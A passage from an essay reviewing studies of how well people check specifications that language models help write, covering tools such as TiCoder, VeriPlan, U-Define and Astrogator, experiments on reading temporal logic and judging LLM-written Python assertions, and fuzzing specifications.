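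They also ran TiCoder with a reference solution in place of the user, so that every answer was right. Within five questions, the share of tasks on which the top suggestion was correct rose by an average of about 46 percentage points. An earlier paper on the tool, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), reports that TiCoder needed an average of 1.7 questions to reach a test that matched the user's intent on one benchmark and 1.5 on another. Ten questions were not enough for 13% and 4% of the tasks, respectively. One confirmed test is a useful constraint, but far from a sufficient set of constraints.

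### Rules in plain language

A test settles only one case, so some tools ask people to confirm general rules instead. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for planning everyday tasks such as cooking a dinner or scheduling a week. GPT-4 extracts rules from the user's request, fits them to templates in temporal logic, and translates the formulas back into English. The user ticks the rules that are right and sets a slider for how strictly each should apply. A model checker then tests the plan, and the language model has up to three attempts to produce one that passes. A rule with a low setting is less likely to be included in the check, so a plan can pass while breaking it.

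Twelve people tried the full tool and three versions with parts removed. They rated the full tool higher than a language model alone on plan quality, usefulness and satisfaction. These ratings are opinions, and the study did not measure whether the final rules matched what people wanted. People did notice some bad translations. In the version where users could not review the rules, five of the twelve gave up after at most two attempts because the tool had misunderstood their requests.

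Subtler errors are harder to notice in an English paraphrase. One of VeriPlan's templates formalizes "There is a dinner party on Wednesday 6:00PM" with a formula that, on its most charitable reading, is

$$\Box\big((\text{Wednesday} \wedge \text{6:00 PM}) \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{dinnerParty}\big).$$

Since $\Diamond$ means "eventually", a party on Thursday would satisfy the formula. But a language model translating the formula back into English might easily be misled by the names in it and write "there is a dinner party on Wednesday at 6:00 PM", which the user would approve.

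Four participants did not understand what the slider's percentages did. The tool's successor, *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), replaced the slider with a choice between hard rules, which a model checker enforces, and soft preferences, which a language model rates from one to five stars. Twelve everyday users each planned a holiday, a wedding or a dinner with the full tool and with one or both types of rule removed. Participants rated the full tool higher than a plain language model on quality, usefulness and satisfaction, and changed their constraints fewer times when using it. They also made fewer changes with the full tool than with soft preferences alone, but did not rate it significantly higher on any rating.

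Fewer changes are not always a good sign, because slow checks discourage people from refining a specification, whatever its quality. People changed their constraints least when the tool offered only hard rules, partly because each check took about three minutes and they felt less inclined to explore. They also rated this version less useful than the full tool.

Five participants in the study also refined their constraints, turning a soft preference into a hard rule after seeing a plan that didn't satisfy it. In the VeriPlan study, one participant learned from a proposed plan that a patient could return to the waiting room partway through, an option the participant had not considered. Such people could not have written the right specification at the start because they didn't yet know what they wanted.

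Half of U-Define's everyday users were frustrated when a hard rule failed, either because the tool mistranslated it or because the checker missed a violation. In one case, the tool translated a rule that the cook must get a snack *during* the cooking as a rule that the cook must get one at some point. Lee and colleagues report 83% accuracy for the translations, but that figure measures how closely the text resembles a translation by the researchers. Changing a few characters can alter a formula's meaning, and formulas with very different text can be equivalent. Six professionals who tried the tool on their own work relied mostly on hard rules, for matters such as budgets and deadlines.

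In Astrogator, the tool for checking Ansible programs, the user reads the specification itself. Councilman and colleagues designed a formal language that resembles English, so there is no paraphrase to go wrong. For example, a request to copy certain files from a remote machine becomes:

```
copy files with glob="*.war" from remote /tmp to controller /backup
```

The words "remote" and "controller" show the direction of the copy, which would expose the misreading that all six language models shared in the file-copying example. The language also doesn't require details that users can't be expected to know. A user writes "numpy", and a knowledge base supplies the package's actual name on each operating system, so the user has to trust the knowledge base.

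On 21 programming tasks, Astrogator verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. These figures measure how well the verifier performs when given a good query, but not how often a user would approve a bad query.

### How well people read and write formulas

Confirming a specification helps only if people understand it. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how well people understand linear temporal logic, the language of $\Box$ and $\Diamond$, in *Little Tricky Logic*. They began the project after a roboticist explained the logic incorrectly in a talk and nobody in the audience spoke up, though some of them knew the logic. They tested two groups of students who had taken a course covering the logic and a group of researchers who had used it.

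| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% wrong | 28% wrong | 47% wrong |
| Explain a formula in English | 23% wrong | 15% wrong | 24% wrong |
| Say whether a given run satisfies a formula | 12% showed a misconception | 3% showed a misconception | 14% showed a misconception |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others. It counts only the answers in which the researchers identified a misconception, and a yes-or-no question is easy to get right by guessing. But writing formulas was clearly the hardest task, and it is the one a person without a language model has to do.

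The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out "always". For the lift, this means writing $\text{call} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{open}$ instead of $\Box(\text{call} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{open})$. Without the box, the formula covers only the first moment of the run, so a lift that nobody calls at that moment satisfies it even if the door never opens. A frequent error in reading formulas was misunderstanding "until". In this logic, "the door stays shut until the lift arrives" requires the lift to arrive, which about half of the larger student group missed.

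*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) came closest to testing whether people can judge sufficiency. Its 62 participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid, together with a specification in signal temporal logic, which adds numbers and time limits to temporal logic. They had to decide whether the specification was valid, meaning that every plan that met it would win, whether no plan could meet it, or whether some plan that met it could lose. A valid specification is therefore a sufficient constraint set, with winning as the acceptable level.

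Participants answered 45% of the questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have had an expected score of 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer, and were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. Finding one shows that $\mathrm{Sat}(C)$ contains a good design, but participants needed to determine whether it contained a bad one.

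Each specification appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. People preferred the text, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy. The 13 participants who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but were just as confident when wrong as when right. The specifications were small, with at most 49 symbols, and the task was new to everyone, so people who work on one system for years may do better. Training may not be an easy remedy, judging by *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that tried active learning, a standard teaching method.

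### How well programmers judge a language model's assertions

Programmers can judge constraints poorly even in a language they use every day. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals. Each saw short, correct functions with postconditions that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written as Python assertions, and had to say whether the assertions described the functions correctly.

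The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, with confidence of about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that an assertion is correct. If half of all assertions are correct, 59% of those a programmer approves will be correct. If 90% are correct, approval raises the figure only to 93%. Neither experience nor skill in Python predicted who would do well. Programmers spent an average of 123 seconds on the incorrect assertions they caught and 97 seconds on those they wrongly accepted.

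An assertion counts as correct in this study if it never rejects a right answer, even if it accepts some wrong ones. In the example with the biggest gap, a function returns the sorted elements that two lists share, without duplicates. The correct assertion requires every returned element to be in both lists, in order and without repeats, and 92% of the programmers who saw it approved it. They were right by that definition, but an empty list satisfies the assertion even when the lists share elements. An empty list also satisfied GPT-4's contract in Lahiri's version of this task. The incorrect assertion mishandled duplicates in the first list, and only 10% noticed.

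The study provides less evidence on whether people notice that an assertion is too weak, which is the more dangerous fault in a generate, check and repair loop. The programmers also rated how completely each assertion described its function. For correct assertions, these ratings rose with the share of deliberately introduced bugs the assertion could catch, but the correlation was only 0.18. Kaufman and colleagues conclude that developers can distinguish stronger specifications from weaker ones, but such a small correlation means they do so poorly.

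Some of the assertions came with an English comment. Even accurate comments did not significantly improve the programmers' judgments. Comments that left out part of the assertion lowered accuracy compared with exact comments, and raised confidence compared with no comment. The same problems could arise in tools such as VeriPlan and U-Define, where people approve a paraphrase written by a language model.

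Two smaller studies are more encouraging. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people without training in logic used an interface to write temporal-logic queries about how a simulated car behaves, and most understood the results. Some confused "behind" with "in front of", and others ignored constraints they did not understand. Each query described a behavior the user wanted to see, and writing such a query is easier than judging every behavior a specification permits. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), seven master's students completed 42 Dafny specification tasks, and did better and worked faster with an AI tool than without it. The researchers supplied tests that passed only with the right specification, so the students did not have to judge for themselves whether they had finished.

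### What to ask people

Councilman and colleagues argue that the user must check the specification because only the user knows the intent, and they present this as inherent to the problem rather than a design choice. If the language model and the user disagree about what the user wants, the user is right, but the experiments suggest that users often can't tell whether a formula expresses what they want. The argument is also weaker when the user decides for other people. For example, the engineer at the crossing has no special knowledge of what a blind pedestrian needs.

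There is good evidence that human review is the weakest check in the loop when people review formulas. A model checker's verdict on a candidate is almost certainly right, while a programmer's approval of an assertion makes it only slightly more likely that the assertion is correct. It still makes more sense to ask people questions they can answer well than to remove them, because without them nobody would catch a misreading that the language model has built into both the candidate and the constraints.

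The evidence is strongest for refining specifications with concrete cases. Programmers who first judged two tests were about twice as successful at finding the right program, and Greenman and colleagues' participants seemed to find single runs easier than formulas. In Cunha's experiments with Foundry, hand-written scenarios, revised once where needed, led to the intended design in all twelve variants. Part of the advantage is that people have less to decide when they judge a single case. Even if a person judges ten runs correctly, those answers don't specify what should happen in an eleventh. Something else still has to turn them into a general rule, which may fit only those ten runs.

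Counterexamples help people test a suspicion. When ten programmers thought aloud while judging assertions, they used a concrete failing example in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion wrong, usually to confirm an earlier doubt. Responses that involved intuition were wrong in 7 of 12 cases. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool that generates example runs from a formula, so that the formula's author can compare them with the intended meaning and revise the formula. The researchers had a background in logic and still found the tool useful for formalizing dangerous traffic situations, though they report their own experience and not a controlled test. Siu and colleagues also recommend showing examples alongside a specification. They suggest asking people which of several specifications is valid, because people tend to approve a specification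 shown alone.

English paraphrases are good for catching gross mistranslations, and people like them. The evidence that they improve judgment is weak, and an incomplete paraphrase can do harm. Formulas are the worst choice for most users, especially those who have to write them. No experiment has yet tested people on the same specification in all of these forms, so the ranking is based on comparisons between different tasks.

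### Fuzzing a specification

Fuzzing tests software with large numbers of random inputs. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London who has worked on formal verification and fuzzing, recommends fuzzing specifications too. A proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification, so Donaldson considers careful review and testing of specifications more important than ever now that language models write long proofs quickly.

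Random tests can find both faults in the sorting contract. The first version required the output to be in order but not to contain the same numbers as the input. For the input [3, 1, 2], there are 1,000 possible outputs made of three digits, and only [1, 2, 3] is right. The contract accepts 220 of them, so 20 random outputs would reveal the gap about 99% of the time. The version with `<` in place of `<=` fails only when the input repeats a number, as 28% of random three-digit inputs do. Ten random inputs, with correct outputs from a trusted sorting program, would reveal this fault more than 96% of the time.

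Random tests need some way to decide which verdicts are right, and sometimes a second system can provide it. Donaldson's group used Alloy to generate example programs from a formal model of a programming language for graphics chips, then compared the model's verdicts on them with those of the Chromium web browser. Each disagreement meant that either the model or the browser was wrong. A new design usually has no second system to compare against, so a person must judge the examples, and can judge only a few of the thousands that a fuzzer generates. Random runs of Cunha's message queue would include many in which a message loses its Sensitive label, but none would break the invariant, so a person would have to look at one of those runs and recognize the loss as a mistake.

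A tool can make that more likely by choosing which examples to show. If one candidate removes the label and another sends the message back for a retry, asking about a run on which they differ is better than asking about a random one. TiCoder prioritizes tests that split the candidates for the same reason. This works only if at least one candidate behaves differently from the others.
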